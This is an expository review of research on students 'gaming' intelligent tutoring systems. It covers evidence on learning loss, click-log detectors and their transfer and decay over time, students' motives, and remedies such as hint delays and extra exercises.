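Students who choose to ask for help may differ from those who don't, and experiments avoid this problem by assigning students to different kinds of help. In one with summer mathematics assignments, some students could request graded hints on the first three problems, while others could get only the bottom-out hint. The students with graded hints did no better and took longer to finish. *Contextual factors affecting hint utility* compares this with a repeat of the experiment during the school year, when the difference in completion time disappeared. The summer and school-year students differed in prior knowledge, grade level and deadlines, among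 other things, so neither result should be taken as a general rule about hints.

Sales and Pane also describe an experiment with the Cognitive Tutor, published in 1995, in which only some students could request hints. Those students finished the lesson faster, but the researchers could not detect a difference in learning. So the evidence that hints teach anything is mixed. If reading the early hints carefully does little for students, then skipping them can't hurt their learning much, and most of the harm from gaming would have to come from not thinking about the step at all.

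### From a gap to a cause

There is reasonable evidence that students who game the software learn less than other students, and some evidence that prior knowledge explains only part of the difference. The argument is weakest where it claims that nothing about these students other than their gaming explains why they learn less. Ruling out every other explanation is much harder, and the 2004 study did not do so.

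Baker and colleagues themselves offered a plausible rival explanation. Some students may spend the whole lesson trying to get answers right rather than to learn, and gaming may be one sign of this. Such students would learn less even on the steps they didn't game. In that case, the researchers noted, software that blocked gaming might reduce it without affecting learning. If students instead game only the steps they find hardest, and lose learning there, blocking it could help. The researchers said they lacked the evidence to choose between these explanations.

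The later finding of immediate harm only somewhat supports the view that learning is lost on the gamed steps. If students game the hardest steps, they would have learned most slowly on those steps even without gaming. Students who put little effort into the tutor may also put little into the post-test, in which case their low scores would understate what they learned.

More data and more elaborate statistics don't necessarily solve this problem. Sales and Pane analysed hint use in a large trial of an algebra curriculum built around the Cognitive Tutor, with 2,108 students who had used the software and 2,918 who had not. They were studying hint requests in general, not gaming, but they faced the same difficulty because nobody had assigned students to ask for more or fewer hints.

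Researchers used three methods to study how requesting hints relates to learning. First, they matched students who often requested hints with similar students who rarely did, and found that requesting hints appeared to lower test scores. Second, they estimated how much of the curriculum's effect came through hint requests, and this estimate was also negative. Third, they estimated how often students in the comparison schools would have requested hints if they had used the software, and compared them with software users who had a similar tendency to request hints. In this comparison, students inclined to request more hints seemed to gain more from the curriculum.

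These results can all be right because they concern different questions. A student who often asks for hints may benefit a great deal from the software overall, even if some of those requests leave the student worse off. A reader who saw only one of the three analyses could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether to discourage hint use. The studies that link gaming to learning could mislead in the same way, and most had far fewer students.

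Changing how easily students can game and then measuring what they learn would be more informative. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* and found that delaying hints and feedback seemed to help students who tended to game. This is some evidence that gaming itself reduces learning, although the delay not only limits gaming but also makes students attempt problems without help.

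Gaming probably makes students learn less when they do it on steps they haven't mastered. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) describes students as typically not trying to learn at all while they game, so it would be surprising if they learned as much as they would by working on the step. How much learning they lose is far less certain, because it depends on what they would have done instead. A student who copies the bottom-out hint loses an insight if they would otherwise have worked out why 5x = 20 was wrong, but loses nothing if they would have stared at the red line until the end of class. In that case, copying the hint at least lets them see the next step.

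## Detecting gaming from click logs

The observers in the 2004 classroom study could watch each student only briefly. Tutoring software logs everything a student does, often for a whole school year, so researchers have built detectors, programs that estimate which parts of a log were gaming. Baker lists questions that his group could study much faster with a detector, such as whether gaming depends more on the student or on the situation.

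For each action, a log typically gives the time, the step, the student's entry or hint request, and how the software marked it. A detector has to infer from these records whether the student was thinking about the material.

### A simple rule and two students

Suppose a detector's only rule is to flag gaming when a student makes three or more attempts at the same step, with each attempt after the first coming within three seconds of the one before. The invented log below shows two students finishing the equation 2 + 3x = 20. Ana has already reached 3x = 18, and Ben is about to.

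| Action | Student | Seconds since previous action | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 14 | x = 3 | wrong |
| 2 | Ana | 2 | x = 4 | wrong |
| 3 | Ana | 2 | x = 5 | wrong |
| 4 | Ana | 1 | x = 6 | right |
| 5 | Ben | 9 | 3x = 18 | right |
| 6 | Ben | 3 | 6 | wrong |
| 7 | Ben | 2 | x 6 | wrong |
| 8 | Ben | 2 | x = 6 | right |

The rule correctly flags Ana's four attempts. She counts upwards until the software accepts a number, and nothing suggests that she tried dividing 18 by 3.

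The rule also wrongly flags Ben's last three attempts. Ben knew from the start that x was 6, but the software required a full equation, and he was correcting the format. The rule doesn't use two clues to this in the log: his number never changes, and he got the previous line right on the first try.

A second condition, that the number must change between attempts, would stop the detector from flagging Ben. But applying that condition everywhere would miss students who guess by entering the same wrong number in one box after another, which is also common. Raising the time limit to ten seconds would catch slower guessers, but it would also flag more students who are honestly correcting mistakes. Most such changes reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

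A student who answers faster than anyone could read the question probably isn't trying, so some early work relied heavily on speed. Joseph Beck's engagement tracing, an early alternative to the detectors described below, used response times to estimate whether a student was still trying. Later detectors combine speed with other clues. Their developers have either had a program learn how to combine the clues from labelled examples or asked an expert.

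### Where the labels come from

Both approaches need stretches of student work that a person has already judged as gaming or not, at least for testing the detector. The first detectors used classroom observations. An observer can see the student's face and what is happening at the next desk, which the log doesn't record. However, the observations gave only a rough estimate of how often each student gamed and did not show which clicks were gaming.

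The other method is the text replay. Software presents a short stretch of the log, called a clip, in a readable layout, and an expert decides whether it shows gaming. For their 2015 comparison of detectors, Paquette and colleagues used algebra clips that each had at least five actions and covered at least 20 seconds. For each action, the expert saw the time, the step, the skill involved, the student's entry and how the software marked it. She labelled 10,397 clips from 59 students and found gaming in 708, or about 7%.

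Baker and Adriana de Carvalho reported in 2008 that text replays were about 40 times faster than classroom observation. The coder doesn't have to visit a school and can work on logs that are years old. The labels also apply to particular clips, so a developer can check a detector's decisions one by one.

Experts disagree about whether a fair number of clips show gaming, though. Paquette and colleagues also used about 600 clips from the scatterplot tutor, labelled by two other experts. One expert found 29 cases of gaming and the other found 33, but they had only 19 in common.

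The two experts gave the same label to about 96% of the clips. That sounds excellent, but gaming is rare, so they would agree on most clips even if they handed out their labels at random. At their rates of labelling, chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is roughly (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0.6. A kappa of 0 means two sets of labels agree no more than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they agree completely. Levin, Baker and colleagues write in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* that researchers often treat 0.6 as the minimum for behaviour that is hard to define, such as disengagement.

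Levin and colleagues' two coders reached a kappa of 0.62 on 60 trial clips, and one of them then labelled the rest. About 5% of the full set was gaming, so the trial probably included only three or four gaming clips, and one more disagreement could have lowered kappa considerably.

A detector can't be expected to agree with an expert much better than a second expert does, so agreement of 0.6 is a more sensible target than 1. Even a detector that matched the labels perfectly would only reproduce the experts' judgement, including any mistakes about students who rush to the bottom-out hint and then study it.

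### Baker's learned detector

Baker, Corbett and Koedinger published their first detector, for the scatterplot tutor, in 2004. *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, describes how that detector worked and presents an improved version from 2005. The log records single actions, but the observers recorded only how often each student gamed, so the detector has to connect the two, which it does in four steps.

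1. It describes every action with 26 numbers, called features. They include how long the action took, what kind of control the student used (a pop-up menu, for example) and how many errors the student had made on the same skill in earlier problems.
2. It calculates a score for the action, a₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …, where each z is a feature, the square of a feature or the product of two features, and each a is a weight. An action whose score is high enough counts as gaming.
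3. It works out what share of each student's actions counts as gaming.
4. It compares these shares with the observers' records. The developers choose the terms and weights that make the two match best.

Statisticians call this a latent response model. The word "latent" refers to the judgements about single actions, which nobody observed directly.

Because the detector uses products of two features, the same click can affect different students' gaming scores differently. A quick attempt might raise the score of a student who has often made errors on the skill, but hardly change the score of one who has not.

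The 26 features give 377 possible terms (the features themselves, their 26 squares and 325 pairs), but the original study had only 70 students. With so many terms to choose from, some combination is bound to fit those students by luck. The developers therefore selected a limited number of terms and tested the models on data they had not used for fitting. Baker argues that researchers should usually leave out whole students. If they leave out only some of each student's actions, a detector can do well by learning those students' habits, and may then fail on new students.

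The detector was meant to find harmful gaming. The 2004 version treated harmful and non-harmful gaming alike during training. The developers trained the 2005 version to find only the harmful kind, which made it considerably better at telling the two apart.

The researchers measured the detector's accuracy with a statistic called A′ ("A prime"). A′ is the probability that the detector can tell a student who gamed harmfully from one whom observers never saw gaming, when given one of each. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. Other researchers call it AUC, the area under the ROC curve.

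The 2005 version scored 0.85 on this test, so it would be right about 17 times in 20. It scored 0.96 at telling students who gamed harmfully from those who gamed without apparent harm, but that score may overstate how well it detects harmful gaming. The two groups differ in how much they learned, and some of the detector's features record how often a student has made mistakes, so it may partly be identifying students who find the subject hard.

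The next test was whether a detector worked on students other than those it was developed on. A new group at the same schools in the 2004 school year gamed 88% more often than the 2003 group. A detector developed on one group was still useful on the other, but it scored 0.76 or 0.77 there, compared with 0.85 and 0.92 on its own group.

Detectors developed on one lesson did not do detectably better than guessing on another. One developed on the scatterplot lesson scored 0.55 on a geometry lesson from the same curriculum, and one developed on the geometry lesson scored 0.53 on the scatterplot lesson.

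Observers hadn't noticed any real difference in how students gamed the scatterplot and geometry lessons, but the logs were different. In the scatterplot lesson, the best signs of harmful gaming included several quick actions in a row and many errors on multiple-choice menus. In geometry, they included repeated hint requests on skills the student had been getting wrong. Two students can use the same strategy and produce quite different logs if one lesson has menus and the other doesn't.

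Training the detector on both lessons together improved its scores on those lessons (0.82 and 0.77), but its score fell to 0.54 on scatterplot work by a different group, the 2003 students.

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2008) reported that a later version of the detector transferred to both new students and new lessons, and could still distinguish two types of gaming with different learning outcomes.

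### Rules taken from an expert

Paquette and two colleagues instead studied how the expert who labelled the algebra clips made her decisions. One of them coded clips alongside her, listened to her think aloud and interviewed her. They concluded that she interpreted single actions and also looked for suspicious patterns across several actions.

The researchers turned both into rules. They listed 19 cues that the expert used, such as a pause so short that the entry must be a guess, or an entry very similar to the one before. They then wrote 13 patterns, each a sequence of two to four actions with particular cues. If any part of a clip matches any pattern, the detector labels the whole clip as gaming. One pattern reads:

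incorrect → [guess] & [same answer/diff. context] & incorrect

In this pattern, a student gets a step wrong, then quickly enters the same answer in a different step and gets that wrong too. For example, a student types 18 in one box, sees it turn red and immediately types 18 in the next. A student who had worked out the second step would rarely get the same number the software had just rejected.

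No single cue is enough to identify gaming. Ben's last two attempts in the invented log were each quick and similar to the entry before, so those two cues alone would wrongly suggest that he was gaming. The patterns reduce such mistakes by requiring certain combinations of cues, although some honest students will presumably still match a pattern.

The expert rules reached a kappa of 0.33 on the quarter of the algebra clips set aside for testing. An earlier learned detector for the same tutor had reached 0.24.

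Paquette and colleagues then tried to improve the rules with machine learning. A program generated many new patterns from the expert's cues and kept the ones that best identified gaming. It also counted how often each cue appeared in a clip. The researchers used these features to build three detectors with naive Bayes. Naive Bayes estimates how likely gaming is from how often each feature occurs in gaming and non-gaming clips, and it treats the features as independent.

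The detector that relied mainly on patterns had the best kappa (0.48) but an A′ of only 0.77. The one that used counts had a kappa of 0.33 and an A′ of 0.88. A third detector, which combined the other two, did well on both (0.46 and 0.90).

Kappa and A′ can disagree because kappa tests the detector's final yes-or-no decisions, while A′ tests only whether it ranks gaming clips above other clips. A detector that ranks clips well but sets the cutoff for gaming too high or too low can have a high A′ and a low kappa.

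Even the detector with the best of these kappas makes many errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips are gaming, and a detector flags 50 clips, of which 25 are right. It misses half the gaming, and half its flags are false alarms, yet its kappa is 0.47. Such a detector can help a researcher compare two lessons, because it will make both kinds of error in each. But a teacher who used it to confront students about single clips would be wrong about half the time.

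### Moving detectors to different software

Paquette and colleagues tested all four algebra detectors, without changing them, on two other mathematics tutors. The scatterplot tutor ran on the same platform as the algebra tutor and had similar hints and error messages. ASSISTments, a web-based tutor for middle-school mathematics, differs more from the algebra tutor. It first asks for the final answer to a problem, and may take students through the steps only if they get it wrong.

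The table gives the kappa of each detector. The scatterplot column uses only the clips on which both experts agreed.

| Detector | Algebra tutor | Scatterplot tutor | ASSISTments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Learned, mainly patterns | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Learned, counts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Learned, combined | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The expert rules were among the weakest detectors in the algebra tutor but the best in the other two tutors, although their lead in ASSISTments was tiny. Machine learning had improved the fit to the algebra tutor, but that advantage disappeared elsewhere. Paquette and colleagues suggest that the learned detectors were overfitted, meaning that they relied on peculiarities of the algebra data as well as signs of gaming.

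The scatterplot figures are slightly inflated, because leaving out the disputed clips makes the task easier. But the rules also scored 0.46 and 0.48 against the full sets of labels from two experts, neither of whom was the expert whose thinking had supplied the rules. This is good evidence that the rules describe more than one person's habits.

The same expert labelled the ASSISTments clips, which may have favoured her own rules, but all the detectors still did worse there. One likely reason is that many students answer a problem in one or two actions. As a result, 73% of clips had fewer than three actions, which left little for patterns of two to four actions to match.

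The expert rules beat the learned detectors by the widest margin in a sample with the usual mix of short and long clips, scoring 0.23 against 0.08 to 0.12. But only 18 of the 520 clips in that sample showed gaming, so a few different decisions could have changed the ranking.

The combined detector's A′ on the same sample was 0.89, almost the same as in the algebra tutor, even though its kappa had dropped from 0.46 to 0.12. This suggests that it still ranked the clips well and that most of the problem was its threshold for labeling a clip as gaming. If so, a developer could label a few hundred clips from the new software and adjust the threshold, which is much less work than building a new detector. The study didn't test this because its purpose was to measure how the detectors performed without changes.

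A 2006 detector made for ASSISTments itself had a kappa of 0.18 on new data, and another from 2013 had a kappa of 0.37. The borrowed rules did better than the 2006 detector but clearly worse than the 2013 one.

This was also a fairly easy test for learned detectors, since all three used cues that an expert had supplied. Baker's 2005 detector used more basic features, such as the type of control on the screen, and failed to transfer even between two lessons of one curriculum. These results also may not extend beyond mathematics, because "the same answer in a different step" might not mean anything in a writing tutor, for example.

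### Using old detectors on new students

Even when a detector is used on only one product, that product changes over time. The Cognitive Tutor is now called MATHia, and Levin and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on its logs from 2005 would work on logs from 2021. By then the software ran in a web browser and made students wait a few seconds between hints. Its list of common mistakes had also changed, so a student's answer that the old software simply marked wrong might now trigger a specific message. Students had probably changed too, if only because they were more used to finding information quickly online.

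The older data had 18,737 labelled clips, and the newer data had 594, of which 31 showed gaming. The researchers described each clip with 153 numbers and trained four kinds of model.

The simplest of the four models, a decision tree, sorts clips by a series of tests, such as whether the student made more than a certain number of errors. It was the closest to the method Baker and de Carvalho used in 2008. A random forest averages many trees. XGBoost, a newer method, builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The fourth model was a neural network. The table shows each model's AUC, the same measure as A′.

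| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005 data, tested on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The decision tree worked almost as well on students 16 years later as on students from its own time. The random forest fell to the level of guessing, and the other two fell below it. Levin and colleagues call this loss of accuracy "detector rot".

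XGBoost's score of 0.33 is worse than chance. Given one gaming clip and one ordinary clip, it rated the ordinary clip as more likely to be gaming about two times out of three. If the old signs of gaming had only become uninformative, it would have been right about half the time, so some of them must now be more common in ordinary clips.

Levin and colleagues suspect that the labels the software attaches to errors caused the problem. The 2005 XGBoost model relied heavily on whether an answer was right, wrong in a familiar way or wrong in an unusual way, and the boundary between the two kinds of wrong answer had moved. The decision tree also used these labels, but with a wider range of other features, including how well the student seemed to know the skill. The study can't isolate the cause, because the interface, the content and the students all changed at the same time.

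The decision tree's 0.72 is also uncertain, because the newer data contain only 31 gaming clips. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.82, so the tree was almost certainly better than guessing but may have lost more accuracy than the table shows.

Expert rules have transferred between systems somewhat better than learned detectors, and a simple learned detector has held up over time much better than complex ones. Levin and colleagues didn't test expert rules on the 2021 data. A rule about re-entering a rejected answer would probably still have worked, because it depends little on the interface. A rule about rapid hint requests might not have, because students can no longer request hints as quickly.

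A random forest trained on the 2021 clips alone scored 0.93, far above the old decision tree. Each round of that test used about three-quarters of the 594 clips for training, which included a few dozen examples of gaming at most. If an expert can label several hundred recent clips, training a new detector looks like a better choice than using an old one of either kind. Levin and colleagues recommend checking detectors built with the newer methods more often, although they don't yet know how often is enough.

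Students may also change their behaviour because of the detector. Baker and colleagues saw students teach each other new ways of gaming, and warned in 2005 that students will learn to fool the detector if the software's response to gaming makes it worthwhile. A student who knows that the detector flags quick guesses only has to wait a few seconds between them.

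## Why students game and what reduces it

A detector can flag a student who is gaming without identifying the reason. A student who finds 2 + 3x = 20 boring and one who can't follow it may click through the same hints but need different remedies.

### Thirteen possible reasons

*Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) lists 13 possible reasons, drawn from earlier research and conversations with teachers and colleagues. Some concern students' goals. A student may want to finish the problems more than to learn from them, which is called a performance goal, or may want more control over the lesson. Others concern attitudes and beliefs, such as disliking mathematics or believing that effort is pointless because people are either born good at it or not. The list also includes frustration, anxiety, a lack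 of self-drive and passive-aggressiveness, which here means resisting the teacher's instructions without seeming to.

The researchers asked 18 teachers who had used ASSISTments, a web-based mathematics tutor, to name the three most likely reasons students game it and cross out any that played no part. Twelve teachers named frustration, and nine of them put it first. Eleven named a lack of self-drive and nine named performance goals. No teacher chose dislike of the tutor or a belief that it was unhelpful, and 11 ruled out a dislike of computers. Tact may partly explain why no one blamed the software, since one of the creators of ASSISTments ran the survey and the teachers knew him personally.

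Several teachers added that many students game on days without computers too. If so, gaming comes partly from habits that students bring to the software.

The researchers also surveyed students in three studies. Two involved Cognitive Tutor classes, with 102 and 108 students aged about 12 to 14, and the third involved 323 students who used ASSISTments. Students answered questions about their goals and attitudes (one item was "Math is boring"), and a detector estimated how much each student gamed. The researchers then checked whether the answers correlated with gaming.

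The answers predicted rather little. Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, conclude from these and related studies that stable goals, motivation and attitudes play only a small role in gaming. Baker reports in *Closing the Loop* that a later model based on lesson design accounted for over half the variation in gaming, almost six times the share that any model based on students' characteristics had reached. The best of those models therefore accounted for about a tenth.

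The questionnaire results weaken, but don't rule out, most researchers' favourite explanation, which was that students game because they have performance goals. Researchers had some reason to favour it, because students in ordinary classrooms who ask for executive help (having the task done for them) also tend to have performance goals. Baker and colleagues also offered it in 2004 as the rival explanation for gamers' poor scores. The first study measured goals with two multiple-choice questions, one of which offered the answer "Problems that I'll learn a lot from, even if I won't look so smart." A 13-year-old can probably tell that a teacher would like that answer, so some students may have chosen it for that reason.

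Vanacore and colleagues found that some differences between seventh-graders using ASSISTments did predict gaming. Earlier achievement was the clearest predictor. A student whose state mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about 27% lower odds of gaming in any 20-second stretch of work. Students who reacted more negatively to mathematics gamed more, while those with more anxiety about it probably gamed less. The anxiety result is only weak evidence against the idea that anxious students game to avoid the risk of failing, since the anxiety questionnaire also covered negative reactions and the two are hard to separate.

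### Boredom, confusion and frustration

Baker and colleagues think passing states such as boredom play a much larger role in gaming than stable attitudes do. A student's attitude to mathematics probably changes little during a lesson, but the same student can go from interested to bored within half an hour.

Boredom is a plausible cause of gaming because it can be hard to escape. Baker describes laboratory studies in the United States and classroom studies in the Philippines that found "vicious cycles", in which a bored student stays bored. But in later studies in American classrooms, students broke the cycle by going off task for a while. A teacher who stops a bored student from chatting might therefore leave gaming as the easiest way to get through the lesson, although that is a guess.

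Vanacore and colleagues interpret the research as linking gaming more to frustration than to general disengagement, and the teachers thought the same. The researchers cite evidence that confused or frustrated students turn to gaming when the software doesn't give them what they need. Baker has proposed that lesson design affects gaming by causing boredom and confusion. A badly explained lesson, for example, would confuse students, who would then game to get out of it. That would explain why both passing moods and the choice of lesson seem to predict gaming better than attitudes do.

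### The student or the lesson

Researchers disagree about whether gaming comes mostly from the same few students in every lesson or from most students in the same few lessons. A school that wants to reduce gaming in its algebra classes should work with those students in the first case and have the lessons rewritten in the second.

Baker and colleagues compared how well the lesson and the student each predicted the amount of gaming, using r², the share of the variation a model accounts for. In a middle-school tutor, a model based only on the lesson had an r² of 0.55, while one based only on the student's identity had an r² of 0.16. In an algebra tutor, both models had an r² of 0.18.

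The researchers still count the tie in favour of the lesson because their lesson model had 21 adjustable numbers and their student model had 58, one per student. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit more of the chance variation. This is a fair statistical argument, but a teacher could have predicted gaming in those algebra classes equally well from a list of names or a list of lessons, so only the middle-school result strongly favours the lesson.

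Muldner, Burleson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *An Analysis of Gaming Behaviors in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2010), where they found that the student was a better predictor of gaming than the problem. They worked mainly with records from six college physics classes that used Andes for homework and test preparation, and they built a detector to label the gaming. They developed the finding in a longer 2011 paper, *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*.

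The two groups may both be right, because a problem is a much smaller unit than a lesson. Two problems in the same tutor usually share a toolbar, a layout and a style of hint, but two lessons can differ in all of them. If confusing design drives students to game, gaming will vary little from one problem to the next, and most of the variation will be between students. Muldner and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against blaming individual problems, but weaker evidence against blaming lessons.

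The ASSISTments records from Vanacore and colleagues contain signs that both the problem and the student influence gaming. Their detector found gaming by 94% of students at some point in nine half-hour sessions, but none on 74% of the problems. Students gamed more on "check all that apply" questions than on those where they had to type a number. Some students also gamed far more than others. The average student gamed in about 5% of 20-second clips, while 9% of students gamed in at least 10% of theirs.

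Each student produced more than 200 clips, so a detector with even a low rate of false alarms would flag nearly everybody at least once. This could explain why the 94% is so far above the 10% to 40% of students that Baker, Walonoski and colleagues give as the usual range.

The most important cause of gaming may be how the student and the lesson fit together, which asking which of the two matters more could miss. Students tend to game on steps that they personally find difficult. A step on negative numbers might lead one student to game and not another, and knowing only the student or only the lesson would not predict this well. Baker and colleagues point out, however, that most students who meet a difficult step don't game it.

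### Features of heavily gamed lessons

To find out why students gamed some lessons more than others, Baker and colleagues described about 20 algebra lessons using 79 features, from the reading level of the hints to whether problems included fantasy elements (such as being a rock star). A program had labelled about 1.2 million student actions as gaming or not gaming.

Many of the features associated with gaming made a lesson unclear. They included toolbar icons whose meaning wasn't obvious, hints about abstract principles, the same number standing for two different things in one problem, and no indication of where to start. Students also gamed more when problems contained only mathematics. Some story text seemed to reduce gaming, and it didn't much matter what the story was about. Equation-solving lessons were an exception, because students gamed them less even though they had no story text.

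A model that combined a group of eight related features with two others accounted for about 56% of the variation in gaming between lessons. That figure is probably too high, because with 79 features and only about 20 lessons, some features will match the pattern of gaming by chance. If the researchers tested every feature separately, chance would produce about four significant results at the usual 5% threshold, and they report three. It is plausible that confusing lessons lead students to game, and this fits the evidence on frustration, but the specific features need testing on other lessons.

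### What students say while they game

The research so far infers a student's state of mind from clicks and questionnaires. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* instead uses what ten students, nine undergraduates and one graduate student, said they were thinking as they solved chemistry problems in StoichTutor. The software teaches conversions between quantities such as grams and moles. If a student was silent for more than five seconds, a researcher asked them to keep talking.

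The researchers divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 of them, a third, contained gaming. They also sorted what students said into four kinds of self-regulated learning, in which students direct their own work towards a goal. The table shows how often each kind appeared.

| | Gaming clips (39) | Other clips (78) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words spoken | 105 | 74 |
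| Taking in information, including reading hints aloud | 46% | 24% |
| Planning | 21% | 27% |
| Describing a step just taken or about to be taken | 46% | 51% |
| Noticing an error | 26% | 19% |

Students talked more while they gamed, even after the researchers controlled for how talkative each student was. They also tended to go straight from a hint to an entry. One student read out a hint about where to put a molecular weight of 32.04 grams and then said, "I'll just put 3204 here." When students weren't gaming, they more often stated a plan first.

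The researchers see gaming as a maladaptive form of self-regulation, in which students react to the software's hints and error messages instead of planning. They conclude that it isn't simply a lack of mental effort. They recommend teaching students to plan and monitor their work, and warn against relying only on preventing or penalising gaming.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Reading a hint aloud counts as taking in information and also adds to the words a student says, so students could produce both of the clearest differences by reciting hints they have barely thought about. The link between hints and immediate entries is also partly circular, because the researchers looked for hint abuse and guessing when they decided which clips were gaming.

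The results on planning and on noticing errors are doubtful for another reason. The published 95% confidence interval for the planning odds ratio runs from 0.54 to 0.55, which is impossibly narrow for 117 clips and suggests a calculation error. The percentages mean that students planned in about 8 of the 39 gaming clips and 21 of the 78 others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The study gives some reason to doubt that students who game the software aren't paying attention. But its participants were ten volunteers who talked to a researcher in exchange for a $15 gift card, and they may not think much like a 13-year-old at the back of a classroom.

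### Less gaming and more learning

A remedy can reduce gaming without improving learning, so the table separates the two results for the main remedies.

| Remedy | Gaming or misuse of help | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging requests, with a 10-second delay | Two-thirds fewer help requests | No detectable overall difference |
| Charts of students' actions | Less gaming | Not measured |
| Detecting gaming and giving extra exercises | Less gaming | Better among students who gamed |
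| Feedback on help-seeking | Fewer help-seeking errors | No detectable improvement |
| No hints or marks until the end of the assignment | Not measured | Slightly worse on average, possibly better for the heaviest gamers |
| Algebra games | Not measured | Slightly better with one game, no clear difference with the other |

### Delaying the hints

The obvious way to stop students from racing through hints is to make them wait. Cognitive Tutors were already delaying the bottom-out hint when Murray and VanLehn wrote in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help* (2005) that they knew of no research testing whether delays worked.

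The researchers ran an experiment with 60 students who had not yet studied the material covered by their Calculus Tutor. The students read a printed tutorial for about 45 minutes, took a 28-question pre-test, solved five multi-step problems with the tutor and took a matching post-test. To discourage 27 randomly chosen students from asking for help, the researchers asked them not to request it unless they really needed it and told them to expect a substantial delay. The tutor waited 10 seconds before answering each of their requests.

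Discouraged students asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times for the others. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

Among the 28 students with the lowest pre-test scores, the half who were discouraged from misusing help gained 4.9 points out of 28, and the other half gained 1.8. Murray and VanLehn suggest that stronger students already used help sensibly, so they didn't need discouraging. That may be right, but a difference this large among so few students would occur by chance about one time in ten even if discouragement had no effect.

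Students in both groups who asked for more help also scored lower on the post-test, even after the researchers adjusted for pre-test scores. If the requests had been the main cause of the lower scores, cutting them by two-thirds should have raised scores noticeably. It didn't, which suggests that many requests were a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of it. An experiment with 60 students could still have missed a modest benefit.

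Vanacore and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that discouragement reduced hint use without affecting overall performance. Baker and colleagues cite it as showing that gaming students found new strategies that still worked. Baker also writes more generally that delays between hints appear to lead students to find such strategies.

The original paper fully supports the first reading but only slightly supports the second. Murray and VanLehn saw "a few instances" of one new trick. The Calculus Tutor sometimes offered help without being asked when a student selected a step, so some students kept selecting and cancelling a step until help appeared. The researchers give no count and say only that their intervention may have prompted the behaviour. The trick also wouldn't work in a tutor that gives hints only on request. These few cases don't show that students generally defeat delays.

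The experiment also didn't measure gaming itself. Some of the missing hint requests may have been sensible, and the unrequested help may have made up for them. Delaying hints might do more harm in a tutor that doesn't offer unrequested help. Nor can the experiment separate the effect of the 10-second wait from the effects of the warning about it and the polite request to hold back.

### Removing the last hint

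Deep Thought, a tutor for logic proofs, goes further than a delay by omitting the bottom-out hint, so a student who clicks through all the hints still has to work out part of the step.

This removes the main reward for clicking through hints, and there is some indirect evidence that the reward matters. Baker and colleagues compared algebra lessons and found somewhat more gaming in those where the last hint more often told students what to do, though the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance (p = 0.09).

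The drawbacks of removing the last hint are easier to predict. A student who doesn't understand the second-to-last hint would get no further help from the software. Goldin and colleagues' estimates also suggest that the most abused hint may be the most useful one. Students could also switch to guessing.

Baker and colleagues similarly object that attempts to make gaming impossible have made help less useful to students who weren't gaming.

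### Responding to students who game

The alternative is to leave the hints unchanged and respond only when a student games. In 2006, Baker, Corbett and others built a system with an animated dog that looked pleased when a student made an effort and frustrated when the student gamed. The system also gave students who had gamed extra exercises on the material they had skipped.

Compared with students who used the ordinary tutor, students with the dog and the exercises gamed less, and those who gamed learned more. The extra exercises make gaming less worthwhile, since a student who copies 3x = 20 − 2 soon meets another question about subtracting from both sides. They also give the student a second chance to learn the step. The exercises therefore seem more likely than the dog to explain the better learning, but students received both, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

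This is the most encouraging result of these remedies because it covers both gaming and learning. Baker credits one other system, which Arroyo and colleagues tested in 2007, with both effects. He adds that such systems take a long time to build and are hard to scale up. The tests lasted only about a week, and Baker and colleagues think students may well find ways round such systems in time, because the systems respond to gaming without addressing its causes.

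An easier response is to let students and teachers see what the software has recorded. Walonoski's master's thesis, *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2005), took this approach. Two later studies found that showing students graphs of their actions reduced gaming. The graphs might make students reflect on how they are working, or just make them feel watched. Vanacore and colleagues note that neither study measured learning, and that a student willing to game the tutor might also game the graph.

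### Teaching students to ask for help

Roll and colleagues treat help-seeking as a skill that software can teach. A student has to recognise when they need help and then get the right kind. Their Help Tutor worked alongside the geometry tutor. It compared each of the student's actions with the model of good help-seeking and gave feedback on errors, such as asking for the next hint too soon.

In the Help Tutor's first classroom evaluation, students made fewer help-seeking errors while they had it. But the researchers found no evidence that students had learned the help-seeking skills or learned more geometry.

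Students may have obeyed the messages without learning the rule behind them, or they may have already known the rule and wanted the answer anyway. The group's next version added direct instruction on help-seeking and exercises in which students assessed their own knowledge. Baker's summary of the field lists Roll and colleagues' later work among the systems that reduced gaming, but not among those that improved learning.

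### Rewriting the lesson

If confusing lessons cause gaming, designers could reduce it by making the lessons clearer, without policing students. Baker planned an experiment on this with a heavily gamed algebra lesson on systems of equations. One group would use the lesson as it was. A second would use a version with a giant arrow showing where to work next and fewer purely abstract hints. A third would get those changes plus story text to make the problems more interesting.

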